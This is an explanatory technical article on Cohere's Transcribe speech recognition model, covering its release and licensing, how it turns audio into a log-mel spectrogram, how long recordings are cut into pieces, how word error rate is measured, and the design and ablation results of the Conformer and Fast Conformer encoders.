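# Architecture and training of Cohere's Transcribe speech recognition model

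## What Transcribe is and the ideas needed to follow it

Transcribe is an automatic speech recognition (ASR) model, which turns recorded speech into written text. The Canadian company Cohere released it on 26 March 2026 as cohere-transcribe-03-2026. It has about two billion parameters, the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and covers fourteen languages: English, German, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Greek, Dutch, Polish, Arabic, Vietnamese, Mandarin Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Anyone can download it from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. On the day of its release, it ranked first for English on the Open ASR Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public comparison of speech recognition models.

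Cohere Labs' *Cohere Transcribe*, the documentation page that goes with the download, lists five authors: Julian Mack, Ekagra Ranjan, Walter Beller-Morales, Bharat Venkitesh and Pierre Richemond. Cohere Labs is Cohere's research arm.

### Why a text company built a speech model

Cohere sells language models and search tools to businesses, and Cohere (2026) introduced Transcribe as its first audio model. In BetaKit's *Q&A*, Cassie Cao, who heads the company's multimodal division, gave commercial reasons for the model, saying that organizations process masses of audio every day and that voice is a popular way for people to work with software. Cohere's product page, *Transcribe*, lists the intended uses: searchable archives of recordings, transcripts of calls and meetings, and spoken input that sets off automated work. In all of these, the transcript is an intermediate product. The move into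 audio therefore seems a fairly small step, because Cohere's other products can index speech, search it and answer questions about it once it is text. The company planned from the start to build Transcribe into North, its platform for AI agents in the workplace.

Cohere also promotes Transcribe on privacy. According to VentureBeat, businesses until recently had to either send their recordings to a closed commercial service and worry about where the data would end up, or run an open model on their own machines and accept worse transcripts. Cohere presents Transcribe as a model that businesses can run themselves without accepting worse transcripts, but it also hosts the model for customers who don't want to run it. Access through Cohere's API (an interface that lets other programs call the model over the internet) is free up to a usage limit, and customers with heavier needs can rent a dedicated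 installation.

### What is open about it

Cohere calls Transcribe "open source", as does The Decoder's headline, *Cohere releases open source model that tops speech recognition benchmarks*. VentureBeat's term, "open-weight", is more exact, because Cohere has published the weights and the inference code but not the training data or the training code. The weights are the trained values of the model's parameters, and the inference code runs the finished model. The weights are under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including for profit. Cohere describes the training data in outline but has not disclosed its cleaning pipeline or its method for balancing the mix. When BetaKit asked Cao about the data, she said she could not comment much.

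With the weights, outsiders can run the model, inspect it, train it further or convert it to other formats, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch or check for themselves whether the training set includes recordings from the public tests.

VentureBeat also presents the licence as an advantage over Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recognizer, because Transcribe allows commercial use from the first day. That seems mistaken, since OpenAI released Whisper under the MIT licence, which also allows commercial use.

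### The later versions

Cohere has since released three related models. One of them, Transcribe Arabic, whose full name includes the date 07-2026, is what Cohere calls a fine-tune, meaning that the company trained the finished March model further on Arabic speech. It covers only Arabic and English.

Cohere announced Transcribe 2 and the smaller Transcribe 2 Nano on 7 December 2026, again under Apache 2.0. Both can mark when each word occurs, detect the language automatically, and either keep or drop filler words and repetitions. Local Model Watch, a Japanese site that tracks downloadable models, gives their sizes as 2 billion and 450 million parameters in *Cohere Transcribe 2 (2B/450M) 音声認識モデル* (2026), and dates the Nano files on Hugging Face to 5 December. The site also reports that Transcribe 2 has the same kind of encoder and decoder as the March model, with two extra output parts for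 word timing.

### One sentence, from sound to text

Suppose someone takes four seconds to say "The meeting with Dana starts at nine on Monday morning." A microphone turns the sound into a waveform, a series of air pressure measurements. Transcribe works with 16,000 measurements per second, so it receives the sentence as a list of 64,000 numbers. The software around it converts recordings made at other rates and averages stereo channels into one.

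A single measurement carries almost no information about speech, because a vowel is a pattern of vibration that stretches over hundreds of them. The first step therefore converts the waveform into a log-mel spectrogram, a table of sound energy, on a logarithmic scale, by time and pitch band. *Cohere Transcribe 2B*, which documents a copy of the model converted by the open-source voice assistant project OpenVoiceOS, reports that the table gains a column every 160 measurements, or every hundredth of a second, and that each column has 128 pitch bands. Four seconds of speech fill about 400 columns, or 51,200 numbers. This step is fixed arithmetic, with no trained parameters.

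The encoder then turns the whole spectrogram into a sequence of vectors that describe the speech. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, such as (3, −1, 0.5), which has length three. After training, stretches of sound that resemble each other in ways that matter for the task tend to get similar vectors, although a person could rarely say what any single number in them stands for. Transcribe's encoder shortens the sequence eightfold, so the 400 columns become about 50 vectors, one for every 80 milliseconds. Each vector is 1,024 numbers long when it reaches the decoder, so the output contains about 51,200 numbers, as many as the spectrogram, but arranged in fewer, much longer lists.

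The vector for the 80 milliseconds in which "Dana" begins also carries information from the rest of the sentence. The operation mainly responsible is attention, by which each position in a sequence draws a weighted mix of information from other positions. It works in three steps:

1. From the vector at each position, the model computes three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Trained parameters determine how.
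2. To update one position, the model compares its query with the key of every position. Each comparison multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, which gives a single score, high where query and key match well. (In practice the model also divides the scores by a constant to keep them in a workable range.)
3. The model turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, multiplies each position's value by its weight, and adds the results.

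For scores s₁, s₂, … the weight of position i is exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …). Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first position contributes most of the mix. Training shapes the queries and keys, and therefore which positions contribute to which.

The decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time. A token is a unit of text from a fixed list, which has 16,384 entries in Transcribe. Common words usually have their own token and rarer words break into pieces, so "Dana" might take one token or two. At each step the decoder computes a probability for every token on the list, and in the simplest procedure the software picks the most probable one. The software adds that token to the decoder's input for the next step and repeats the process until the decoder produces a special token that marks the end of the transcript. Before the first word,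 the decoder also receives a few tokens that specify settings, including the language. The user has to choose the language because the March model can't detect it.

At each step, the decoder gets context from attention over the tokens so far and information about the sound from cross-attention. In cross-attention, the queries come from the decoder's tokens, while the keys and values come from the encoder's 50 vectors. When the transcript has reached "The meeting with", most of the weight should fall on the few vectors that cover the name that comes next. If the sound there is unclear, the decoder relies more on the text so far. This helps with mumbled words, but it can also lead the decoder to write a fluent phrase that nobody spoke.

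For this sentence, the encoder runs once and the decoder runs once per token, perhaps a dozen times. Cohere gives this difference as its reason for putting more than 90 percent of the parameters in the encoder.

### Counting errors

The standard measure of a transcript's accuracy is word error rate (WER). It needs a reference, a transcript that people have made or checked and that counts as correct. Suppose the model's output for the sentence above is "The meeting with Donna starts nine on Monday early morning". Software lines up the two texts in whichever way gives the fewest differences:

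| Reference | the | meeting | with | Dana | starts | at | nine | on | Monday | – | morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | the | meeting | with | Donna | starts | – | nine | on | Monday | early | morning |
| Error | | | | substitution | | deletion | | | | insertion | |

The alignment is necessary because the missing "at" shifts everything after it. A plain comparison of sixth word with sixth word, seventh with seventh and so on would mark "nine", "on" and "Monday" as wrong, although the output contains all three. With S substitutions, D deletions, I insertions and N words in the reference,

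WER = (S + D + I) / N = (1 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 30%.

Transcribe's average on the English leaderboard at release was 5.42 percent, or roughly one error in every eighteen words.

WER can exceed 100 percent because N is fixed and the number of insertions has no limit. If a speaker says only "yes" and the output is "yes thank you", two insertions over one reference word give 200 percent. If a recording contains no speech, N is zero and WER is undefined. Cohere Labs describes Transcribe as "eager to transcribe, even non-speech sounds", so the words it produces from background noise alone need a separate measure.

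WER also weights every word equally. Transcribing "Dana" as "Donna" may put the wrong person in the meeting, but it counts the same as transcribing "the" as "a". Two systems with equal rates can therefore differ a good deal in usefulness, depending on whether their errors fall on names and numbers or on small words that a reader would correct without noticing.

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the leaderboard cleans a model's transcript and the reference transcript before comparing them, so that some differences don't count as errors. The procedure removes punctuation and capitalization, standardizes spelling, turns number words into digits and deletes fillers such as "um". This is fair to models that format text differently, since "nine" and "9" are both good transcripts of the same sound. However, the resulting score doesn't measure whether a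 model gets commas, sentence breaks and capitals right, which matters to anyone reading the transcript.

Chinese and Japanese are written without spaces between words, so a word count depends on how the text is split. Korean uses spaces, but particles and endings attach to words, and one wrong ending would make the whole unit count as an error. For these three languages Cohere reports character error rate (CER), which applies the WER formula to characters instead of words. The Japanese sentence 会議は九時に始まります ("the meeting starts at nine") has eleven characters. If a system writes 十 (ten) for 九 (nine), the CER is 1/11, about 9 percent, even though the meeting time is now wrong. CER and WER percentages are not directly comparable. Transcribing the single word "Dana" as "Donna" gives a WER of 100 percent but a CER of 50 percent, because one of the four letters changes and one is added.

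### Measuring speed

The usual measure of speed is RTFx, the duration of the audio divided by the time the computer needs to transcribe it, so a higher number is faster. Srivastav and colleagues list Transcribe at 525, or about seven seconds for an hour of audio.

RTFx depends on both the model and the hardware. The leaderboard runs every open model on the same hardware, an NVIDIA A100 data-center graphics processor, so its figures are comparable with one another but hard to apply to other machines. OpenVoiceOS ran the full-precision version of its converted model on a six-core desktop processor without using a graphics card, and measured an average of 0.30 seconds of computing per second of audio, an RTFx of about 3.

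The leaderboard also feeds the processor up to 64 recordings at once, which keeps it fully busy. The figure of 525 therefore describes a server working through a backlog of recordings. Someone who dictates a single sentence can't use it to predict how long the text will take to appear.

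## From sound wave to log-mel spectrogram

Software called the feature extractor turns a recording into a log-mel spectrogram. Hugging Face (2025) publishes the code for Transcribe's extractor, which uses ordinary settings. OpenVoiceOS found that it does the same calculation as the standard extractor in NeMo, NVIDIA's toolkit for speech models, including the formula for the number of columns. This fits Cohere's description of its approach as a simple recipe with most of the development effort spent on data.

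### Preparing the waveform

The first step, averaging stereo channels into one, is usually harmless, but some call centers record the caller and the agent on separate channels, and averaging mixes the two voices. Transcribing each channel separately avoids this. Developers who pass in a list of stereo recordings need to average the channels themselves, because Hugging Face's code computes the average for lists but never uses it.

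The next step is to resample the recording to 16,000 measurements per second. A given rate can represent frequencies up to half its value, here 8,000 hertz (vibrations per second), and very little above that helps distinguish one speech sound from another. The rate also has to match the one used in training. If the software read a recording made at 44,100 measurements per second as if it had 16,000, every sound would last 2.8 times as long and its frequencies would be lower by the same factor. In practice, the resampling has to happen when the file is loaded, because the next program, whose code Hugging Face (2026) also publishes, stops with an error if the caller gives any other rate. Cohere Labs nevertheless describes the resampling as automatic.

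The extractor then adds dither, which is faint random noise. On a scale where the loudest possible measurement is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.00001, about a third of the smallest step that a 16-bit audio file can record. Dither is usually added because digital files can contain perfect silence, stored as a run of exact zeros, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Transcribe has a second safeguard against that, described below, so the dither may be mostly inherited from older speech software. Lhotse, a speech data library, lists dither among the standard steps of Kaldi, an older speech toolkit. The code derives the noise from the length of the clip, so the same clip gets the same noise no matter which other recordings the computer processes alongside it.

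The last step on the waveform is pre-emphasis, which strengthens high frequencies relative to low ones. From each measurement x[t] the extractor subtracts most of the one before:

y[t] = x[t] − 0.97 · x[t − 1]

A slow vibration hardly changes between neighbouring measurements, so the subtraction nearly cancels it. If 0.52 follows 0.50, the result is 0.52 − 0.485 = 0.035. A fast vibration can change sign from one measurement to the next, and then the subtraction makes it larger. If −0.50 follows 0.50, the result is −0.985. The formula multiplies a vibration of 100 hertz by about 0.05 and one of 4,000 hertz by about 1.4. Vowels have most of their energy at low frequencies, while consonants such as "s" and "f" are fainter and have most of theirs at high frequencies, so pre-emphasis brings the two closer in strength.

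### From waveform to pitch bands

The extractor then divides the waveform into overlapping windows of 400 measurements (25 milliseconds), each starting 160 measurements (10 milliseconds) after the last. Each window gives one column of the spectrogram, usually called a frame. Because the mouth keeps moving, the window has to be short enough that a speech sound stays roughly constant within it, as it does over 25 milliseconds. The window also has to be long enough to contain a few vibrations of the voice. A deep voice at 100 hertz vibrates two and a half times in 25 milliseconds.

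Cutting out 400 measurements with hard edges would create sudden jumps, which look like high frequencies that nobody produced. The extractor therefore fades each window in and out by multiplying it by a smooth bump, the Hann window:

w[n] = 0.5 − 0.5 · cos(2πn / 399), for n from 0 to 399

The fading almost erases the edges of each window, which is one reason neighbouring windows overlap by 15 milliseconds. A sound at the edge of one window is nearer the middle of another.

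A Fourier transform then measures how much of each frequency the window contains. For a given frequency, it multiplies each number in the window by the corresponding value of a cosine wave and adds up the products to get a, then does the same with a sine wave to get b. The energy at that frequency is a² + b². The ratio between a and b gives the phase, meaning the vibration's position in its cycle, which the extractor discards. The software pads the 400 measurements with zeros to reach the transform's 512 points, a power of two that suits the fast algorithm for this calculation. The result is 257 energies, one every 31.25 hertz from 0 to 8,000 hertz.

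People hear the difference between 200 and 300 hertz easily and the difference between 7,000 and 7,100 hertz barely, if at all. The mel scale converts frequency into steps that are closer to equal for the ear. Hugging Face's code uses the default version in librosa, an audio library, which for a frequency f in hertz is

m = 3f / 200 below 1,000 hertz, and m = 15 + 27 · ln(f / 1,000) / ln(6.4) from there up.

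(Many textbooks instead give m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f / 700), a similar curve with different units.) The extractor spaces 128 bands evenly on this scale. Each band is a weighted sum of energies, and the weight is highest at the band's center and falls to zero by the centers of the neighboring bands. The centers are about 23 hertz apart at the bottom and about 190 hertz apart at the top, and 42 of the 128 lie below 1,000 hertz.

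### Logarithm and normalization

The energies in the bands still range over many orders of magnitude, and a few loud vowels would swamp everything else. The extractor therefore takes the natural logarithm of each energy E, after adding a tiny constant:

L = ln(E + 2⁻²⁴)

The constant is about 0.00000006 and is the second safeguard against taking the logarithm of zero. This reason comes from a code comment in the version of the extractor in vLLM, an open-source program for running models on servers. The logarithm also turns multiplication into addition. Doubling the amplitude of a recording makes every energy four times as large and raises every L by the same amount, about 1.39.

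Finally, the extractor normalizes each band separately. It computes the band's mean μ and standard deviation σ over the whole clip, and replaces every value by

(L − μ) / (σ + 0.00001)

Each band then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Doubling the amplitude added the same amount everywhere, and subtracting the mean removes it, so the encoder gets nearly the same input from a quiet recording as from a loud one. The subtraction also removes nearly all the effect of a microphone that dulls the high bands by a constant factor, and most of the effect of pre-emphasis. Pre-emphasis probably still raises faint high sounds further above the constant added before the logarithm and makes them suffer less from low-frequency energy that spills over in the Fourier transform.

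Normalization also has drawbacks. The extractor can't finish the first column until it has the whole clip, which is awkward for live captions. Normalization also amplifies whatever is in a band, even if that is only noise. A telephone call recorded at 8,000 measurements per second contains nothing above 4,000 hertz, and resampling can't restore what is missing, so about 28 of the 128 bands carry only faint residue, which normalization stretches to the same spread as the speech in the lower bands. It does the same to a clip of nothing but soft background hum, which may be part of why Transcribe tends to output words when there is only noise. Users can't turn normalization off. Hugging Face's documentation page for the model, *CohereAsr*, lists a normalization option that is off by default, but the code always normalizes regardless of the setting.

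### What the spectrogram keeps and what it loses

For a clip of 35 seconds, the sizes are as follows:

| Stage | Amount of data |
|---|---|
| Waveform | 560,000 measurements |
| Windows | 3,500 × 400 = 1,400,000 numbers |
| Fourier energies | 3,500 × 257 = 899,500 numbers |
| Log-mel spectrogram | 3,500 × 128 = 448,000 numbers |

The spectrogram is only a fifth smaller than the waveform. Its main advantage is a sequence 160 times shorter, with 3,500 positions instead of 560,000. The encoder then shortens the sequence another eightfold.

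The clearest loss is phase, the position of each frequency within its cycle. Two waveforms with the same frequencies but different phases can look quite different and sound almost the same. Phase is mostly unhelpful for recognizing words, since it changes with the exact moment a window begins. The original waveform can't be recovered exactly without phase, but transcription doesn't require recovering it.

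The mel step loses more pitch detail at high frequencies than at low ones. A voice at 200 hertz also vibrates at 400, 600, 800 and so on, and these multiples appear as separate ridges in the low bands. If the voice rises to 220 hertz, the fourth ridge moves from 800 to 880 hertz, more than three bands up. Below 1,000 hertz, there are more mel bands than Fourier frequencies, so the mel step loses hardly any detail. Near 8,000 hertz, one band covers about a dozen Fourier frequencies and the ridges merge. The low bands therefore still show the rising and falling pitch that can change the meaning of a syllable in Mandarin and Vietnamese.

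A model can also take the waveform directly, as Facebook's 2020 speech model wav2vec 2.0 does. Its first layers learn their own filters during training. Such a model could in principle use phase or learn better bands than the mel scale. But it has to learn from data what the fixed arithmetic provides without training, and its first layers have to process all 560,000 measurements. The spectrogram was the safer choice for Cohere, which wanted a conventional design.

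### Recordings longer than 35 seconds

The extractor applies these steps to single clips of up to 35 seconds, and it cuts anything longer into pieces before the dither step. One reason is to reduce computation. Attention compares every position with every other, so an uncut hour would need about a hundred times as many comparisons as the same hour in 35-second pieces. Hugging Face's documentation gives the threshold as 30 seconds in one place and 35 in another, but the code does not cut clips between 30 and 35 seconds long.

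The procedure works as follows:

1. If 35 seconds or less remain, they become the last piece.
2. Otherwise the code looks at the stretch from 30 to 35 seconds after the start of the current piece and divides it into tenths of a second.
3. It computes the average energy of each tenth and cuts at the start of the quietest one.
4. The next piece begins at exactly that measurement, and the code returns to the first step.

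In an 80-second recording, if the quietest tenth of a second in the first search begins at 32.4 seconds, the second piece starts there and the next search runs from 62.4 to 67.4 seconds. If the code then finds the quietest point at 64 seconds, the last piece starts there and is 16 seconds long. The 55-minute earnings call that Cohere Labs uses as an example would produce roughly a hundred pieces.

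Each piece is normalized and transcribed separately. The software then puts the transcripts in order, drops empty ones and joins the rest with a space, or with nothing for Chinese and Japanese.

The pieces don't overlap, since the code that cuts the audio starts each one where the last one ended. The documentation also says that they don't overlap. The code that joins the texts doesn't remove repeated words, so if the pieces overlapped, the words at every cut would appear twice. Speech Technology's *Cohere Releases Cohere Transcribe* and a comment in Hugging Face's joining code both describe overlapping chunks, probably because the setting for the five-second search is named "overlap_chunk_second". vLLM's documentation still describes a setting of the same name as an overlap, although a user had pointed out in vLLM's *Wrong timestamps if audio > 30s* (2026) that it is only a search window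 there too.

Cohere Labs also gives a maximum file size of 25 megabytes. The limit presumably applies to Cohere's hosted service, because the downloadable code has none. A 25-megabyte file holds about 13 minutes of uncompressed 16-bit audio at 16,000 measurements per second, so users need to compress or cut longer recordings first.

### What a cut can cost

Searching for a quiet spot makes the code less likely to cut through a word, but it can still happen. The code has to cut somewhere within the five seconds, even if the speaker doesn't pause. The quietest tenth of a second may then be the brief closure of the lips before a "p" in the middle of a word. With loud music in the background, the quietest moment may have little to do with the speech.

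A cut between two words can also cause errors in punctuation and capitalization. In *Can Cohere somehow handle punctuation and capitalization on chunk boundaries?*, a developer adding Transcribe to Microsoft's Foundry Local, a program for running models on one's own computer, reports that "Best of them come from the UK" became "Best of them. Come from the UK." The words are right, but the model treated the end of the piece as the end of the sentence. Neither requiring longer silences before a cut nor adding extra audio around each piece helped. The developer had used a separate program to make the cuts, but with the built-in method the model also transcribes each piece without the audio that follows it.

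Cutting the audio into pieces probably affects names more than ordinary words. Suppose a speaker says "Dana" clearly at second 20 and mumbles it at second 40. If both mentions are in the same piece, the encoder could draw on the clear one, and the decoder would already have "Dana" in its text. If a cut falls between them, the model has neither, and the second mention may come out as "Donna". Even when the sound is clear, the spelling of a name can change from "Katherine" to "Catherine" partway through a transcript.

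Real overlap between pieces would solve part of this. A reply to kamalkraj in *MEDASR*, on Google's developer forum, recommends pieces of about 20 seconds with two seconds of overlap for Google's medical speech recognizer, so that words at a boundary appear whole in at least one piece. The software then has to work out which words the two transcripts share. Two seconds of overlap also wouldn't help with a name introduced 20 seconds earlier. The decoder would need the text of the previous piece for that, and vLLM's list of planned work on speech models includes feeding in such context. Transcribe's input format seems to have a place for earlier text, since the settings tokens begin with a marker for the start of a context. Hugging Face's code leaves that place empty, and filling it would help only if the model had learned to use it in training.

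## The Conformer encoder

The encoder shortens the log-mel spectrogram eightfold, then passes it through 48 layers with the same structure but different trained weights. Each layer is a Conformer, which Cohere's documentation describes as a speech-optimized variant of the Transformer, the attention-based design behind most language models. Gulati, Qin and colleagues at Google introduced the design in *Conformer* (2020). Transcribe uses Fast Conformer, a version from NVIDIA that needs less computation.

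### Local detail and long context

Some differences between words depend on very short events. The voice starts perhaps 50 milliseconds after the lips open in "pat", but almost immediately in "bat". To detect this difference, a model has to compare neighbouring moments in the right order, and the same comparison works wherever the sound occurs in the recording.

Other differences depend on several seconds of speech. People pronounce vowels differently, so whether a speaker said "Dana" or "Donna" can depend on how they say other words, which may be anywhere in the clip.

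Convolution suits the short events. It replaces each value in a sequence with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbors, using the same weights everywhere. With the weights −1, 0 and 1, for example, it subtracts the previous value from the next one. The values 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.8, so the output is large where a sound suddenly gets stronger, as when the lips open. Training sets the weights. The number of weights, three here, is called the kernel size.

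Attention suits the long context because its weights depend on what each position contains, and every layer can connect any two positions directly. Gulati and colleagues argue that attention is less good at fine local patterns, while convolution needs many layers or parameters to cover a long stretch. A convolution with a kernel of nine reaches four positions to either side. At Transcribe's 80 milliseconds per position, 48 layers of such convolutions could reach about 15 seconds each way, but the information would have to be preserved through dozens of intermediate steps.

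### From 3,500 columns to 438 vectors

vLLM's code for Transcribe shows how the encoder shortens the sequence. Three convolutions run over the spectrogram one after another. Each takes a patch of three columns by three pitch bands, computes weighted sums of the nine values, and moves on by two steps instead of one. This halves both the number of columns and the number of bands, rounding up. For the 35-second clip:

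columns: 3,500 → 1,750 → 875 → 438

bands: 128 → 64 → 32 → 16

Each convolution applies many sets of weights to the same patch and produces one table per set, usually called a channel. Fast Conformer uses 256 channels, and Transcribe presumably does too. That gives 16 × 256 = 4,096 numbers for each of the 438 positions. A trained matrix then reduces these to 1,280, the width of the encoder.

Each vector draws on 15 columns, or about 165 milliseconds of sound, and shares seven of those columns with the next vector. This overlap keeps a 50-millisecond consonant from falling between vectors. The consonant's details have to fit among the 1,280 numbers of one or two vectors, so the encoder picks up the finest timing here, before the first Conformer layer. Fluent speech has very roughly 10 to 15 sounds per second, and the encoder has 12.5 vectors per second, so shortening the sequence much more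 would start to squeeze several sounds into each vector.

Shortening the sequence also reduces the computation in each layer. With 438 vectors, attention compares about 192,000 pairs of positions. The original Conformer shortens the sequence only fourfold, so it would have 875 vectors and about 766,000 pairs, four times as many. The rest of a layer works on one position or a few neighbours at a time, so its computation only doubles when the length doubles. In a 35-second clip, the pairwise work is only about 5 percent of the multiplications in one of Transcribe's layers, so most of the reduction comes from halving the work in the rest of the layer. For an uncut hour of audio, the pairwise work would account for most of the multiplications.

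### One layer, step by step

A layer takes in 438 vectors of 1,280 numbers and returns 438 vectors of the same length. Gulati and colleagues define it with four equations, where x is the input and y the output:

x₁ = x + ½ · FFN(x)

x₂ = x₁ + Attention(x₁)

x₃ = x₂ + Conv(x₂)

y = LayerNorm(x₃ + ½ · FFN(x₃))

FFN is a feed-forward module and Conv is a convolution module. vLLM's code for Transcribe uses the same order and factor of ½.

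Each module adds its output to its input, so it only has to learn a correction to that input. The information an early layer extracts from the audio can therefore pass through dozens of later layers largely intact. The additions also make deep stacks of layers easier to train.

Each module begins with a layer normalization, which the equations leave out, and another one ends the layer. It takes a single vector, subtracts the mean of its 1,280 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a trained scale and shift to each number. This keeps the values in a steady range however many corrections have piled up. (The normalization in the feature extractor works along the other direction, on one pitch band across the whole clip.)

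The feed-forward module handles each position separately:

FFN(x) = W₂ · swish(W₁ · x + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ makes the vector four times as long, 5,120 numbers in Transcribe, and W₂ brings it back to 1,280. Between them, the swish function, swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged (5 becomes 4.97) and pushes large negative ones close to zero (−5 becomes −0.03). Without a nonlinear function between them, the two matrices could do no more than a single matrix. An ordinary Transformer layer has one feed-forward module, after the attention, whereas a Conformer layer has one at each end and halves the contribution of both. Gulati and colleagues took this idea from an earlier design called Macaron-Net.

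The attention module works as in the first section, with two additions. It has several heads, which are smaller attention operations that run side by side with their own queries, keys and values, so that different heads can pick out different relations. It also takes distance into account. The score that position i gives to position j is

s(i, j) = [(qᵢ + u) · kⱼ + (qᵢ + v) · p(i − j)] / √d

Here q is a query, k is a key, and d is their dimension within one head. The vector p(i − j) represents how far apart the two positions are and in which direction. The model builds it from sine and cosine values and a trained matrix. The trained vectors u and v are the same for all positions.

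The first product in the brackets compares the content of two vectors, and the second depends on the distance between them, so a head can favour the position just before the current one, whatever sound it contains. Without the second product, attention would ignore order, and shuffling the 438 vectors would shuffle the results without changing them. Because the formula uses distances rather than absolute times, what the model learns about two sounds 240 milliseconds apart applies equally 2 seconds into a clip and 30 seconds in. Gulati and colleagues add that using distances helps the model cope with clips of different lengths.

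The convolution module comes next and has five steps:

1. A trained matrix turns each vector into 2,560 numbers, which form two halves, a and b.
2. A gate multiplies each number in a by 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵇ), a factor between 0 and 1. Large values of b let the number through, and strongly negative ones block it.
3. A convolution runs along time, separately for each of the 1,280 numbers in the vector. With a kernel of nine, the new value at time t is w₋₄ · g[t − 4] + … + w₄ · g[t + 4], where g is the output of the gate.
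4. A batch normalization rescales each of the 1,280 numbers with statistics collected during training, and swish follows.
5. A second trained matrix mixes the 1,280 numbers.

The convolution in step 3 is "depthwise", meaning that it doesn't mix the 1,280 numbers with each other, so it has only 9 × 1,280 = 11,520 weights. A convolution that mixed them would have 9 × 1,280 × 1,280, or 14.7 million, and the matrices in steps 1 and 5 already mix them with fewer weights.

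Fast Conformer uses a convolution kernel of size nine, and Transcribe presumably does too. Each position covers 80 milliseconds, so the kernel spans 720 milliseconds, or a few syllables. The "local" patterns it captures are therefore longer than a single consonant, whose details are already in the vectors.

### How much each part contributes

Gulati and colleagues turned a Conformer back into a Transformer one change at a time to find out which parts of the layer matter. They kept the total at about 119 million parameters throughout. They trained every model on LibriSpeech, 970 hours of audiobook recordings, which has an easier test set ("clean") and a harder one ("other"). The table gives WER in percent, and each row includes the changes above it.

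| Model | Clean | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Full Conformer | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Simpler function (ReLU) instead of swish | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| No convolution module | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| One feed-forward module instead of two | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| No relative positions | 2.4 | 5.6 |

The last row is essentially a plain Transformer. On the harder recordings, the full Conformer makes 23 percent fewer errors than this Transformer of the same size.

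Removing convolution raises the error rate on the harder set by 0.4 points, while removing relative positions raises it by 0.6, so the table doesn't quite support Gulati and colleagues' claim that convolution is the most important difference. The order of the changes may explain part of this, because convolution also carries information about which sound came first, and relative positions probably matter more once it is gone. Removing relative positions from an otherwise complete Conformer would have separated the two effects.

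The exact arrangement of the modules seems to matter less. On a harder development set, the full model has a WER of 4.4 percent. Putting convolution before attention, using a single feed-forward module, or adding the outputs of the two feed-forward modules at full strength instead of half each gives 4.5. The set has about 50,000 words, so this difference is about 50 words, and a second training run could reverse it. Running convolution and attention in parallel and joining their outputs is clearly worse, at 4.9.

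Kernel size also had little effect. On the harder test set, kernels of 3, 7, 17, 32 and 65 gave WERs of 4.39, 4.44, 4.38, 4.29 and 4.46 percent. Gulati and colleagues chose 32, the best of these, but a kernel of 3 was only 0.1 points worse. The number of heads had a similarly small effect, with WERs between 4.3 and 4.5 percent for 4 to 32 heads.

Another group also got better results with the Conformer. *Recent Developments on ESPnet Toolkit Boosted by Conformer* (2020) compares it with the Transformer in ESPnet, an open-source speech toolkit, as part of experiments on 25 collections of recordings. On the test set of AISHELL-1, a Mandarin collection, CER is 6.7 percent with the Transformer and 4.7 percent with the Conformer. The comparison probably overstates the Conformer's advantage somewhat, because the only altered recordings used to train the Transformer were sped up or slowed down.

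### What Fast Conformer changed

*Fast Conformer with Linearly Scalable Attention for Efficient Speech Recognition* (Rekesh, Koluguri and colleagues, 2023) began with where the original Conformer spent its computing time. In a model of about 120 million parameters, the convolutions that shorten the sequence took over 20 percent of that time, even though they only prepare the input for the layers. The NVIDIA team made four changes and measured the encoder after each one. Speed is in 20-second clips processed per second on an A100 graphics processor, operations are in billions of multiply-and-add steps, and WER is on LibriSpeech's harder test set.

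| Encoder | WER (%) | Speed | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Conformer | 5.19 | 169 | 143.2 |
| Eightfold shortening instead of fourfold | 5.11 | 303 | 92.5 |
| Depthwise convolutions for the shortening | 5.12 | 344 | 53.2 |
| 256 channels there instead of 512 | 5.09 | 397 | 48.8 |
| Kernel of 9 in the layers instead of 31 | 4.99 | 467 | 48.7 |

Together, the changes make the encoder 2.8 times as fast with about a third of the operations. The eightfold shortening increases speed the most and doesn't hurt accuracy. The number of operations removed is a poor guide to the time saved. Depthwise convolutions remove over 40 percent of the remaining operations but raise the speed by only 14 percent, while the smaller kernel raises it by 18 percent despite removing almost none. This is probably because depthwise convolutions do little arithmetic for each number they fetch from memory,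 so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

The small improvement in WER didn't appear in every test. Rekesh and colleagues also trained both designs on 25,000 hours of English speech, with two common ways of producing text from the encoder's vectors. With connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which predicts text directly from each vector, Fast Conformer was better on all four tests. With a transducer, which adds a small network that keeps track of the text so far, it was slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on two. WER rose most on Mozilla's Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, from 7.87 to 8.18 percent. Overall, Fast Conformer seems about as accurate as the original Conformer, with a third of the computation.

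Earlier designs had also tried to shorten the sequence further. Efficient Conformer halves the sequence at points spread through the encoder, so its first layers still process long sequences. Squeezeformer shortens the sequence in the middle and lengthens it again at the end. When Rekesh and colleagues compared the three models using CTC, Fast Conformer had the lowest WER and needed 51.5 billion operations, compared with 101.3 billion for Efficient Conformer and 91.0 billion for Squeezeformer.

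CTC was one obstacle to eightfold shortening, because it needs more vectors than there are tokens in the transcript. If the tokens are single letters, most of LibriSpeech's training recordings have too few vectors after eightfold shortening. Rekesh and colleagues solved this by switching to longer tokens. Transcribe's decoder doesn't have this restriction, since it can produce any number of tokens from the same vectors.

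The speech translation experiment is closer to Transcribe's design because it joins the encoder to a Transformer decoder. The whole system became 1.66 times as fast at translating English speech into German text, and its score for similarity to human translations rose slightly, from 31.0 to 31.4. The speedup is smaller than 2.8 times because a faster encoder does little to speed up the decoder. In another task, where the output was long compared with the audio, the whole system became only 10 percent faster.

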